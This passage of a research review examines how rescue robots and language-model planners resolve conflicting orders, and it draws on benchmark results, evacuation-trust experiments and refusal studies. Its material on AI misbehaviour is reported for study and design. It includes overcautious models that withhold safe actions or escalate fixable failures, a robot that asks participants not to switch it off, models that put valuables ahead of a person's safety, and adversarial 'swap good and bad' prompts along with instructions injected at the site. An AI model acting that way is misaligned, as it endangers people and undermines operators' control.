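- Plea rule: when PleaHeard then not Withdraw within 2 minutes
- Gas rule: when GasAtLimit then Withdraw within 30 seconds

The tool checks for five kinds of fault, which could appear here as follows:

| Fault | Meaning | Stairwell example |
|---|---|---|
| Situational conflict | The rules clash in some circumstances | The gas reaches the limit 30 seconds after the plea. The robot must withdraw within the next 30 seconds but may not do so for another 90. |
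| Vacuous conflict | A rule causes a clash every time it applies | Someone adds a rule that the robot must withdraw within a minute of any plea |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule would change nothing | A second gas rule requires withdrawal within one minute |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules prevent something the robot must be able to do | A new rule forbids driving on after hearing a voice, so the robot can never find a survivor and then reach the stairwell |
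| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still cause an outcome people want to prevent | No rule mentions the battery, so the robot can run out of charge in the corridor |

The tool can detect rules that are too restrictive or insufficient only if people specify what the robot must be able to do and what must never happen. For example, the stairwell rules pass the check if nobody lists a dead battery as a concern.

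In an early study, eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor and a philosopher, wrote 233 rules, and the tool helped them find 40 faults. Kolyakov and colleagues then cut irrelevant information from the explanations and tested the new version on four people. All four understood and resolved faults faster with it, partly because it also autocompleted what they typed. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people without programming experience can repair rules once they see a clear example of the conflict.

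The tool does not suggest repairs, though its developers plan to add this. Adding an exception to the plea rule for when the gas is at the limit would not resolve the stairwell conflict. The robot checks a rule's conditions when the event happens, and the gas is still at 8 percent when the woman speaks, so the two-minute ban would start anyway.

People could shorten the ban to 20 seconds and apply it only when the gas is below the limit. The robot would then always have time to withdraw, but hardly any time to question her. Or they could replace the ban with a duty to report her location within ten seconds, and let the operator decide how long the robot stops. Either repair removes the clash, but the choice between them depends on how much her request should count, which no logical check can determine.

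A design mistake can make a robot break sound rules. Calinescu and colleagues describe a care robot that engineers had inadvertently designed to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. A separate tool compared a model of the design with the rules and found a case in which the robot took five minutes to call for help instead of four because it was fetching ingredients. A rescue robot that finished mapping a room before responding to gas would have the same fault.

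SLEEC conditions are also usually either true or false, while distress comes in degrees. Assadi and Inverardi use fuzzy logic, which gives a statement a truth value between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a user counts as dressed if the values of their clothes add up to at least 0.8. A user wearing only a sock (0.12) and a hat (0.11) scores 0.23, so the curtains stay closed. A rescue robot could grade a victim's distress from voice and breathing in a similar way, though a gas limit should remain a strict cutoff. Someone would again have to choose the numbers and the threshold for distress.

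### Language models as planners

A language-model planner receives instructions, a description or images of the scene, and a list of available actions, and proposes the robot's next action. Engineers can rank commands in the instructions, for example by writing "The gas protocol overrides the operator's orders, and the operator's orders override requests from victims." A longer set of such rules is often called a constitution.

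In the stairwell, such a planner could use what the woman says. If she mentions her silent neighbour on the stairs, the planner could connect this with the order to search there, tell the operator and propose a short stop. A multiplexer cannot take her words as input, and the SLEEC rules above treat every plea alike. But the planner has to reach sensible conclusions reliably, and tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it often would not.

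#### Tests of written constitutions

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV, a Google DeepMind benchmark based on robot camera images and hospital injury reports. Models must judge whether an instruction is undesirable, such as crushing rubbish with the robot's gripper while a curious child stands close by. With the best constitution, the model agreed with human judgements 84.3 percent of the time. When a language model revised one constitution by looking for problems in each rule and amending it, agreement rose from 68.7 to 80.6 percent.

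*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on decisions that robots and AIs face in science fiction. Its main results cover 189 possible answers on which three human raters fully agreed. It also tested the model with an adversarial prompt instructing it to swap its ideas of good and bad.

| Constitution | Agreement with raters | Agreement in the adversarial test |
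|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Asimov's three laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended once by the model | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The gain from having a constitution comes partly from the test itself, because with a constitution the model only had to identify whether an answer broke the rules, while without one it had to assess whether the answer was desirable. The adversarial results are more useful for rescue robots. One amendment made Asimov's laws work better in normal conditions but much worse against a hostile prompt. The most resistant constitution was over 300,000 characters long, too long for any commander to review before a mission. A short, specific rule such as "withdraw at 10 percent gas" might resist hostile prompts just as well, because applying it doesn't require a concept of good or bad.

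#### Directions in a fire and physical limits

Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, asked five models which way to go in a burning building, running each prompt 100 times. In the simple version, all five models chose the exit every time. The harder version also mentioned important thesis materials elsewhere in the building. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash still chose the exit every time, and GPT-4o chose it 98 times, but the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it only 67 times and Llama 3 8B only 46.

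In 32 of its runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the person to fetch the documents. In one, it chose a server room listed only among the possible answers. This is a single scenario with older models, but it is close to a rescue robot's problem, since adding one sentence about something valuable was enough to make a model put that thing ahead of a person's safety.

Models can also recognise a danger and still ignore a limit. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 on the second version of ASIMOV. On average, they identified the likely injury in 92.3 percent of written scenarios. On video, accuracy was 40 percentage points lower for GPT-5 and 27 lower for Claude Opus 4.1.

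Another part of the test gave models a physical limit, such as a maximum load, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Depending on the model, between 38.6 and 75 percent of responses broke the limit. Smaller models generally did worse throughout the benchmark. This matters in rubble, where a robot without a communications link may have to rely on a small onboard model. More computing time for reasoning helped all the models, and extra training on physical limits produced models that beat the leading ones.

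#### The newest results

By November 2026, the best models were better at avoiding harm but often too cautious. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on generated scenes from homes, workplaces, industrial sites and public places. The model had to proceed, refuse, ask for information, proceed with safeguards, recover from a failure or call for human help. A decision counted as fully correct only if the model chose the right response, identified the risk and proposed a workable action. The table gives results for some of the models on 540 tasks that showed events unfolding over several images.

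| Model | Fully correct | Held back when it was safe to proceed | Proceeded when it should have refused, asked, added safeguards or called for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 42.1% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 36.8% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 26.3% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.8% | 31.6% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26.9% | 22.8% | 22.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 also asked for human help in 22.2 percent of cases where the robot could have recovered by itself. These requests may only be a nuisance while the link works, but nobody can answer them once it is lost.

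Even when GPT-6 Astra correctly chose to proceed with safeguards and identified the risk, its proposed handling of that risk failed 27.1 percent of the time. A robot with the same weakness could recognise the danger from rising gas nearby and still set a useless limit.

Safety training can make a model hand over too many failures it could have fixed. Cui and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 40,000 safety examples, which raised its share of fully correct decisions from 13.1 to 27.4 percent. But the share of fixable failures it handed over also rose, from 7.1 to 55.6 percent.

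Google DeepMind's newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, points out that a good result would not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. An incident commander would have to specify those permissions.

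Users may not use Google DeepMind's current planner for rescue work. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), reports significant gains in following safety instructions but forbids using the robotics models for safety-critical work, including where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury.

*Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) concludes from earlier research that safety cannot depend on the language model's reasoning alone. One system it describes, RoboGuard, turns general safety goals into specific limits for the current situation and changes unsafe plans before the robot carries them out. In the stairwell, the model could propose how to use the remaining time, and a separate program could enforce withdrawal at 10 percent.

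### Permissions that change during a mission

Priorities may need to change after a robot has set out. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, describe DroneResponse, a rescue-drone system they were developing with firefighters and other emergency responders. It stores permissions separately from the software that makes decisions. Before a drone starts tracking a possible victim in a river, its software checks whether the drone may do so without human confirmation. People can grant that permission during the flight, or withdraw it if, for example, the weather becomes too poor for the drone's image recognition.

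People can also prevent a drone from making its usual low-battery return while it is doing something critical. In a man-overboard scenario based on discussions with the US Navy, the software automatically cancels the return if the drone has found someone and no other drone or rescue crew is nearby. When the battery runs out, the drone lands on the water and acts as a beacon. A person can still restore the automatic return.

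A commander could make a similar change in the stairwell by letting the robot stay as the woman's radio link instead of saving enough charge to return. The robot has 25 percent charge and needs 22 percent to get back, so once it has used more than three points, it can no longer complete the withdrawal that the protocol requires at 10 percent gas. By changing the battery rule, the commander would also make the gas rule impossible to follow, perhaps without noticing.

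The software should therefore recheck all the rules before it accepts a new permission, and show the commander what else it would change. Here it could offer to shut the robot down completely before the gas reaches the limit, if the hardware can do this without making a spark. Each permission also needs an expiry time, because the commander cannot withdraw it after the link fails.

Separating the rules from the rest of the software makes them easier to change. Calinescu and colleagues note that developers can update rules that act as an outer check without fully retraining the robot. They also list an unsolved problem, which is how to adapt to new norms during operation without losing the guarantees from earlier checks.

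### Unforeseen cases and forged orders

| | Unforeseen cases | Predictability | Proof of who issued a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplexer | Passes on the highest-ranked input even if it makes no sense | Engineers can list the result for every combination of inputs | Identifies the input, but not the person using it |
| SLEEC rules | Give no guidance unless an event matches a rule | People can check the rules in advance, but the robot may still misread an event | Depends on how engineers define an order |
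| Language-model planner | May find a sensible answer or invent a bad one | Can give different answers to the same prompt | Cannot establish it from words alone |

Suppose the woman says she can reach the valve feeding the gas leak but needs the robot's lamp to find it. Nobody wrote a rule for this. Her words have no effect on the multiplexer, and under the SLEEC rules they count as an ordinary plea. A language model might infer that staying could stop the gas from rising, which would help her and anyone on the stairs. It might also misidentify the valve she means. The best arrangement is probably for the model to pass the idea to the operator, or to keep the lamp on if the link is down, while a fixed check still makes the robot leave at 10 percent. But a fixed check only covers dangers somebody listed, so it would not stop the model from encouraging her to turn the wrong valve.

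None of the three approaches can prove who gave an order. A multiplexer ranks the joystick highly whoever is holding it. A language model may read "The commander says the gas sensor is broken, so keep going" and have no way to check whether the commander said it. Engineers can add a digital signature for this purpose:

1. Before the mission, the agency gives each authorised person's device a secret key and stores a matching public key on the robot.
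2. The device uses its secret key to sign each order, along with the time and a serial number.
3. The robot checks the signature with the public key and rejects orders that are altered, out of date or repeated.
4. The robot looks up the sender's role and what that role may order or override.

The robot should check the signatures on orders outside the language model and keep verified orders separate from anything it hears or reads at the site. Otherwise, a sentence shouted in the corridor or painted on a wall could end up among the model's instructions. A signature proves only that someone used an authorised device, so if the operator leaves a tablet unlocked, a stranger can send validly signed orders.

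Victims have no keys, so the robot cannot verify their pleas this way. It can still use information from someone in the rubble, but that person should never be able to raise the gas limit or change who is in command.

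## How do people respond when a robot refuses or contradicts other instructions?

A priority order determines what the robot does, but people on the scene still choose whether to follow its directions, and the operator may accept a refusal or override it. In several experiments, people followed robots they had good reason to doubt, which could lead them into danger in a disaster. There is less evidence on how operators react when a robot refuses an instruction.

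### A robot in the smoke

Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether people would follow a robot in a fire after watching it make mistakes. They published the results in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), and Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the set-up. The 42 volunteers, most of them college students, did not know the real purpose of the study.

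A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room, where they filled in a survey about robots and read an unrelated magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. With some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the right one. With several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

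After the conference room door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing with its arms to an exit at the back of the building. They had never used that exit, and it had no exit sign, unlike the doorway they had entered through.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it perform poorly minutes earlier. The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller tests of other failures. In WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two stood beside it without heading for either exit, and three went to the front door and asked the experimenter what was going on. The five who did not follow must have been in the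 smaller tests. In one of these, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure for people under time pressure, and some participants mentioned its lit sign. But the smoke was in the hallway that led back to the front door, so people avoiding it might have tried another exit even without the robot. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust (more trust than the robot's abilities justify), though very few people took part in that test. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, but with so small a sample the true rate of following it could be about 89 percent.

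A larger experiment produced a similar result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm during what their 112 subjects thought was an ordinary robot study. The robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95.28 percent followed. This percentage matches 101 of 106 people, so it probably excludes a few subjects. Evacuation took less time when several robots guided people, although people waited just as long before setting off.

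### When a crowd or a person disagrees with the robot

In the 2016 experiment, nobody told participants to go against the robot's directions. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) created that conflict in an online simulation, described in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*. A robot led each participant through a virtual office to a meeting room, driving a pointless figure of eight around some cubicles on the way. The screen then announced an emergency and started a countdown. A crowd of animated people ran to the left while the robot pointed to the right.

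In an earlier run of the same simulation, the robot gave no message, and 78 percent of participants followed the crowd. Each new participant saw one of four messages, which began "Excuse me, would you like to follow me".

| Rest of the message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message at all (earlier run) | 11.9% |
| Nothing more | 22.0% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25.0% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 31.7% |
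| "because I know the closest exit" | 44.1% |

When the robot used the last message, almost as many people followed it as followed the crowd. In a longer version, the robot also explained that it knew where the emergency was and could find an unblocked exit with its camera. No more people followed it than with the short version, and the evacuation took about seven seconds longer.

The most persuasive message worked because it sounded relevant, but it gave people no good reason to prefer the robot's exit, since the two exits were equally far away. There is much weaker evidence that an empty reason such as "because I am a robot" also persuades people, because the difference between 22 and 25 percent could easily be due to chance.

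A crowd seems to reduce overtrust, but the simulation also differed from the smoke experiments in other ways. Its participants sat at their own computers, in no danger and with no physical robot in front of them. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes plans for a better comparison in a real building, where actors posing as participants would ignore the robot's directions.

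Outside emergencies, people are selective about when to obey a robot over a person. In Sembroski, Fraune and Šabanović's *He said, she said, it said* (2017), a robot and a human experimenter gave participants conflicting orders. Participants typically did what the robot asked when little depended on it, such as moving to another chair, but not when the request concerned how to diagnose and talk to patients in a simulated medical task. This is reassuring for rescue work, where a human medic's instruction should normally prevail over a robot's.

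Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) report a less reassuring result in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*. They told 106 people to turn off a robot at the end of a joint task. The robot then asked them not to, and 33 percent left it on. People who had positive attitudes to robots, or who felt tense or uncomfortable about the request, were more likely to agree. Participants who had been in charge of the robot rejected its request faster, which suggests an operator might hesitate less than a colleague.

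An emergency stop should therefore never trigger an appeal from the robot, and any warning about gas should wait until it has stopped.

### Trust after a refusal

The experiments so far concern robots that tell people what to do. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) instead examines robots that decline orders. It introduces the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Benchmark, which combines a small survey with a simulation in which software agents learn when to refuse.

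For the survey, 54 people read ten short scenes in which someone gives a robot a clearly risky order. Most participants were aged 18 to 24 and lived in Ukraine. In one scene, a supervisor tells the robot to carry a crate that is stacked above its rated capacity. Each participant saw one of three responses, chosen at random for each scene:

- The robot complies and lifts the crate.
- It refuses "empathically", saying that it is worried the lift could harm itself or others.
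- It refuses "constructively", saying that it cannot lift the crate safely but can bring a dolly to move it.

Participants gave compliance an average trust score of 2.84 out of 7, compared with 6.11 for empathic refusal and 6.20 for constructive refusal. They rated constructive refusals the safest and saw the most empathy in empathic refusals.

These participants trusted a robot much more when it refused an obviously bad order than when it obeyed. The survey does not show that explanations raised trust, because every refusal included one. Trust was almost the same for the two styles, so it gives little reason to prefer either. Refusing was also right in every scene, whereas an operator at a disaster site often has to judge a refusal without knowing whether it is right.

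In the simulation, an agent receives a series of orders from a simulated person, along with an imprecise estimate of each order's risk. It can obey, refuse in one of four styles, ask for clarification or propose something else. The person's trust then changes according to a formula, which in simplified form is

new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + gain for a safe outcome − loss for harm + gain for an explained refusal

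where λ is the rate at which trust fades. Explanations therefore help to sustain trust in the simulation because the formula rewards them. Kuzmenko and Shvai based the size of such effects on the survey, but the formula for the person's mood also includes a penalty for plain refusals, which no survey participant had rated.

The simulation provides better evidence about the value of having options besides obeying and refusing. When the researchers removed clarifying questions and alternative proposals from their basic learning agent, the share of risky orders that it obeyed with harmful results rose from 1.7 to 5.0 percent. Its accuracy in choosing when to refuse fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results support the earlier case for asking before refusing.

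Kuzmenko and Shvai also tested an agent with a filter that stops it from obeying orders when the estimated risk is high, so the filter's reliability depends on the accuracy of that estimate. They write in their summary that such filters eliminate unsafe compliance, but the agent still caused harm on 1.3 percent of risky orders. With unfamiliar personalities and deliberately disturbed conditions, that figure rose to 8.3 percent, and average trust fell from 0.99 to 0.58.

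In the simulation, the risk limit above which refusal is justified rises when the person's trust or mood falls, which would be dangerous in a rescue robot. Kuzmenko and Shvai write that this makes refusal more likely, but if a robot refuses only above that limit, raising it makes refusal less likely. For example, a robot with a limit of 0.5 would refuse an order with an estimated risk of 0.55, but would obey it if the operator's anger raised the limit to 0.6. An operator's mood may be a good reason to reword a refusal, but it should not change the limit.

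#### Whether blame moved

Survey participants also rated how much they would blame the robot if something went wrong. Kuzmenko and Shvai used these ratings to build a model of blame but did not report the average rating for any of the three responses. Their study therefore does not show whether refusing, or refusing in a particular style, changes how much people blame a robot.

*Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier research on this question. In a 2019 study by Malle and colleagues, participants judged a pilot whose superior had ordered a missile strike that might kill bystanders. They blamed a human pilot more for disobeying than for obeying, but blamed an AI pilot equally for either choice. They also blamed the AI less than the human for disobeying. In a 2022 study by Laakasuo and colleagues, people judged a robot nurse who refused to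 medicate a patient by force at least as favourably as a human nurse who also refused.

Observers may therefore tolerate disobedience from a robot at least as well as from a human subordinate. These studies provide little evidence about how operators react when a robot refuses their orders, because the participants judged as outside observers.

### Saving the innocent or saving more people

Sundvall and colleagues tested how people judge a robot that has to choose whom to rescue. They ran eight experiments. Seven had 3,752 participants in total, and the other was a web survey of about 19,000 people.

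In the basic story, two drunken people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat on a cold autumn day. All three fall into the water and drift apart. A lifeguard, either human or robot, has time to save either the fisherman or the two motorboaters, but not all three. Unlike in many moral dilemmas, the lifeguard cannot choose to do nothing, so participants could not simply be reacting to a robot that stood by.

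In the first experiment, 216 participants rated their approval of the decision on a scale from 1 to 7. When the lifeguard was a robot, they rated saving the fisherman about one point higher than saving the motorboaters. For a human lifeguard the difference was only 0.3 points, which could have been chance. Participants apparently accepted either choice from a person but wanted the robot to save the innocent fisherman, even if one more person died as a result.

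The next two experiments varied the robot's appearance and intelligence. Participants disapproved more strongly when an android, a robot with a human-like body, saved the motorboaters, whether or not the story described it as thinking like a human. They disapproved more strongly of a floating drone that did so only if it could think independently like a human.

In other versions, where the victims were all equally innocent or equally culpable, people preferred the robot to save the larger number. Their preference for the fisherman was therefore based on fault, not on a general dislike of counting lives. When the choice was between one fisherman and one motorboater, participants strongly favoured the fisherman, and the experiment detected no difference between robot and human lifeguards.

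Across the series, people judged robot and human lifeguards most differently when the lifeguard made the choice they considered morally worst. People are therefore likely to react more harshly to a robot that breaks a widely held norm than to a human rescuer who does the same, at least if the robot looks or seems human.

Robots should still ignore fault, as triage does, rather than save the innocent first. A robot that comes across three people in the water can't reliably tell who was drunk or who was steering, and it would be wrong to let someone drown on a guess. But an agency that uses the same triage rule for robots and human rescuers should expect more complaints about the robots. It can prepare by publishing the rule before a disaster and naming the official who approved it. Giving the robots plain, machine-like bodies may also help.

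### How to word directions and refusals

Overtrust and unexplained refusals call for different remedies, because the first concerns mainly people on the scene and the second concerns operators.

A person in smoke may follow a robot even when it is wrong, so the robot should not point to an exit unless it has checked the route or a person outside has confirmed it. Robinette told WUSF that a robot should let people know when it might not be working perfectly. A "guide" sign that stays lit after the navigation has failed wrongly suggests that the robot is working, so engineers should make the sign turn off whenever the robot loses track of its position.

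When a robot knows only that one corridor is dangerous, it could block or mark that corridor and let people choose their own exit. A virtual-reality study, *Modeling competing guidance on evacuation choices under time pressure*, supports this approach. Participants chose between two exits with conflicting cues, and "do not enter" signs influenced them more than "exit" signs did.

An operator may mistake a sound refusal for a fault. If the screen shows only "command rejected", the operator has no reason to believe the robot and may see overriding it as the obvious way to get the mission moving. A useful refusal in the stairwell might read: "Gas 10 percent, limit reached. Returning now. Stairwell photographed, images sent. Only the incident commander can lift the limit." This message is short and identifies who can change the decision. Opening with "I'm worried" would add no evidence and would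 describe a feeling the robot does not have.

Designers should aim for refusals that operators can check, rather than ones that are merely persuasive. In the earlier example, a detector flags 67 of 1,000 orders, of which 18 are harmful and 49 are sound. If operators accept half of all refusals, whatever the reason, and warmer wording raises that share to 80 percent, they would stop about five more harmful orders but also give up about 15 more sound ones.

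Now suppose the robot displays its evidence, and operators accept 90 percent of its correct refusals and 30 percent of its mistaken ones (these percentages are invented). They would stop about seven more harmful orders and carry out about ten more sound ones than if they accepted half of all refusals. Of the two changes, only this one improves results in both directions. The robot's "closest exit" message in the online simulation was the first kind, because it influenced people without helping them choose.

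A robot's tone may still matter. Hopkin, in *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*, reports a study in which robots were more persuasive as peers than as authority figures. According to Őrsi and colleagues, the study used memory and attention tasks, and having the power to punish people made a robot less influential. But Hou, Lee and Jung (2023), in *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?*, found that robots in power can influence decisions more than humans do. Until someone compares a peer's tone with an authority's at an operator's console, it seems safest for the robot to state the reading and the rule neutrally.

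### Injured people and trained crews

The people in these experiments were healthy, mostly young in the smoke tests and the refusal survey, and either safe or in a university building. Some may have assumed that a university would not let its robot lead them into real danger, which would make following it reasonable. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner warns that laboratory results may not hold in an emergency, when people may be tense, confused and inattentive. He calls for tests with real robots under realistic conditions to support simulation results.

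*Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites research by Kuligowski showing that panic is rare in emergencies and that people tend to form crowds and follow them calmly. If so, the volunteers' calm does not by itself make the 2016 experiment unrealistic. The lack of a crowd is a bigger problem, since people leaving a real building would often see others choosing an exit.

An injured person under rubble is in a different position from all of these volunteers. They may have no familiar exit to compare with the robot's advice and no crowd to follow, and if they cannot move, they can only decide whether to answer, keep still or try to dig. They may depend on the robot even more than the volunteers did because they have nobody else to ask, though pain, a head injury or fear of the machine could also make them ignore it. The evacuation results are a good reason to guard against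 overtrust in victims, but the 95 percent figure should not be used to estimate how many would obey.

Vignettes probably predict public reaction after a disaster better than they predict behaviour during one. Someone reading about the fisherman has time to think, knows who caused the crash and has nothing at stake, much like someone reading a news report about a real rescue. An operator deciding whether to override a refusal faces a changing situation with incomplete facts, and may also have a commander asking why the robot has stopped.

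None of these experiments tested rescue crews. The little evidence from exercises and real searches suggests that crews trust too little more often than too much. The ten trained operators in the collapsed Italian hospital kept pressing the stop button. Rescuers at the World Trade Center walked away from slow robots, and commanders in the American mountains did not believe a handler who trusted his dog. These are scattered cases, and only the first is about trust in a robot driving itself.

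Crews also learn from using a robot repeatedly, which a single session with students cannot reproduce. Robinette told WUSF that people pay little attention to fire alarms because so many are false, and that the same could happen with robots. A crew that trains with a robot will learn how often its refusals are mistaken. If most are, better wording is unlikely to stop the crew from overriding the correct ones too.

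## How can a robot's handling of conflicts be tested before a disaster?

A crew should know before a rescue how often its robot's refusals are mistaken. Robots go through many tests before agencies buy them, but these mostly measure how well a robot drives, sees and handles objects. Rule checkers and language-model benchmarks come closer to testing its decisions, but the checkers examine written rules and the benchmarks use described or pictured scenes, so neither tests a whole robot with people around it.

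### What the standard tests measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leads an international group that has produced more than 50 test methods for ground, water and small flying robots. According to NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots*, the tests measure ten qualities, including mobility, dexterity, communication, autonomy and safety, and responders use the results to decide what to buy.

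A typical test is a short task that the robot repeats many times. In one, the robot drives along a 24-metre line, goes around an obstacle and returns to the line. In a dexterity test described by NIST, it repeats a sequence of inspecting, inserting, rotating and extracting nine times. Expert operators control the robot from a place where they cannot see or hear it. NIST requires teams to keep the same robot configuration for the whole set of tests, so that they can't fit a heavy arm for the dexterity tests and remove it for the stairs.

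The standards organisation ASTM International publishes such methods. One of its mobility standards, *ASTM E3311/E3311M-21* (2021), covers remotely operated ground robots, so a person makes the decisions during the test.

NIST counts a robot as 80 percent reliable, with 80 percent confidence, after at least 10 repetitions without a fault, 20 with one fault or 30 with three. A robot that failed one time in five would complete ten repetitions without a fault only about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰).

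RoboCup Rescue, a research competition that began in response to the 1995 Kobe earthquake, similarly has robots repeat each standard test to establish reliability, as NIST reported from the 2017 event in Nagoya. The plan from RoboCup (2021) included tests of dexterity, autonomous and legged mobility, searching, mapping and drone piloting.

None of the tasks that People's Daily Online describes from China's national rescue-robot competition in October 2026 involved conflicting commands. The competition had 29 teams and two categories, high-rise fires and natural disasters. Robots directed by people at a safe distance carried loads up stairs, broke through a concrete slab, looked for signs of life in a mock home and endured about 140 degrees Celsius in a container. The report does not say how the judges scored these tasks.

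Agencies also hold their own trials. The US Department of Homeland Security brought first responders to El Paso, Texas, to assess a robot dog and portable radio networks. In Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026), programme manager Byung Hee Kim mentions teams working deep inside buildings where radio coverage is unreliable. A robot might have to settle a conflict alone there, but the assessment was about extending responders' reach.

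### The DARPA Triage Challenge

The DARPA Triage Challenge resembles a real disaster more than most of these tests do. Teams send drones and ground robots among actors and dummies with simulated injuries, and the organisers made each year's event harder than the last. The final took place in November 2026 at Disaster City in College Station, Texas.

RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the final and $1.5 million with custom-built drones and three Spot robots, according to *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026). The final was set in an outdoor market just after a tornado, with 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings or slumped in cars, and others walked around asking for help. RoboScout had come third in 2024 and second in 2025, both times behind a team called DART, according to DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*.

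The final therefore included pleas, but none of the published measures covers how a robot answers them. Four preliminary "gates" scored finding casualties, sorting them quickly, assessing their injuries, and measuring their heart and breathing rates. The best teams then worked with medics for a combined score, which DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* breaks down as follows:

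| Weight | What counts |
|---|---|
| 25% | Machines locate casualties quickly and accurately |
| 25% | Machines give them the right initial triage category quickly |
| 20% | Medics treat severely injured casualties before they "die" |
| 15% | The team ranks casualties correctly for evacuation |
| 15% | The team picks the right people for the first vehicles |

DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) settle many possible conflicts in advance. A ground robot must stay at least two metres from a casualty, even if moving closer would give it a better reading. Hitting a casualty ends the run. If a small drone may lose its link indoors, its team should set it to land in place, because an automatic return would probably end in a crash.

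The two-metre limit is the closest the challenge comes to scoring a conflict between an order and a protocol. Any breach leads to an emergency stop, whatever the robot's reason for approaching, so the rule tests compliance more than judgement. Teams can also let medics send updates to the robots. An update might contradict a robot's own assessment, but none of the five measures covers how the robot resolves the contradiction.

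Some of the rules would make it harder to test conflicts. Nobody on the team may confirm or reject a triage category that the software proposes, so a robot cannot ask its operator about a doubtful case. The robot may talk to casualties by itself, but the team may not speak to them through it, which prevents the most useful response to the woman near the stairwell. Teams earn 15 bonus points if their machines are autonomous for at least 60 percent of the scenario. In a 30-minute run, operators could take over for 12 minutes and keep the bonus, but teams earn no points for a robot that hands over control at the right moment.

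None of these tests and competitions appears to score how a robot chooses between conflicting commands. This is understandable, because their organisers are still finding out whether robots can do the basic work. At the first gate, a team had to find only 60 percent of the casualties to be eligible for the prize.

### Methods closer to the problem

Researchers can study conflicts by looking for them in records of ordinary missions. Jean Scholtz and colleagues did something similar in 2004 with an urban search-and-rescue competition. They analysed critical incidents, meaning situations in which a robot could damage itself, a victim or its surroundings, and drew lessons for designing operators' screens and controls.

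A reviewer could apply this method to conflicts by marking each moment when a team could not meet both of two demands, and noting which one prevailed and who decided. The 20-minute search before the cranes restarted at the World Trade Center would be one such moment. This approach uses real events, but it can only find conflicts that happened to arise. With a teleoperated robot, it also shows the operator's decisions, which may be quite different from what the software would do alone.

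Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) imagine a robot refusing a request in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, their entry for a challenge at the ICRA robotics conference. Mohammed, a resident with breathing problems and depression, asks the robot to help him relax by fetching his bag, which may contain cigarettes. The home forbids smoking. The robot offers him chewing gum. When he insists on the bag, it infers that he wants to smoke, refuses and suggests something else.

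Paster and colleagues propose two tests. In a simulation, the robot would decide whether to fetch or refuse as the details varied, and testers would measure its accuracy. In a video game, one person would play the resident and another the robot, and testers would measure how long the two took to resolve the request and how satisfied the resident was. They also suggest counting how often the robot resolves a conflict without disobeying, which would be useful for rescue robots too.

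These are proposals, without participants or results. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag might contain only a phone, in which case a test that counted refusal as correct would reward a wrong guess. They also acknowledge that their framework gives no explicit guidance for several users with conflicting goals, which is usual at a disaster site.

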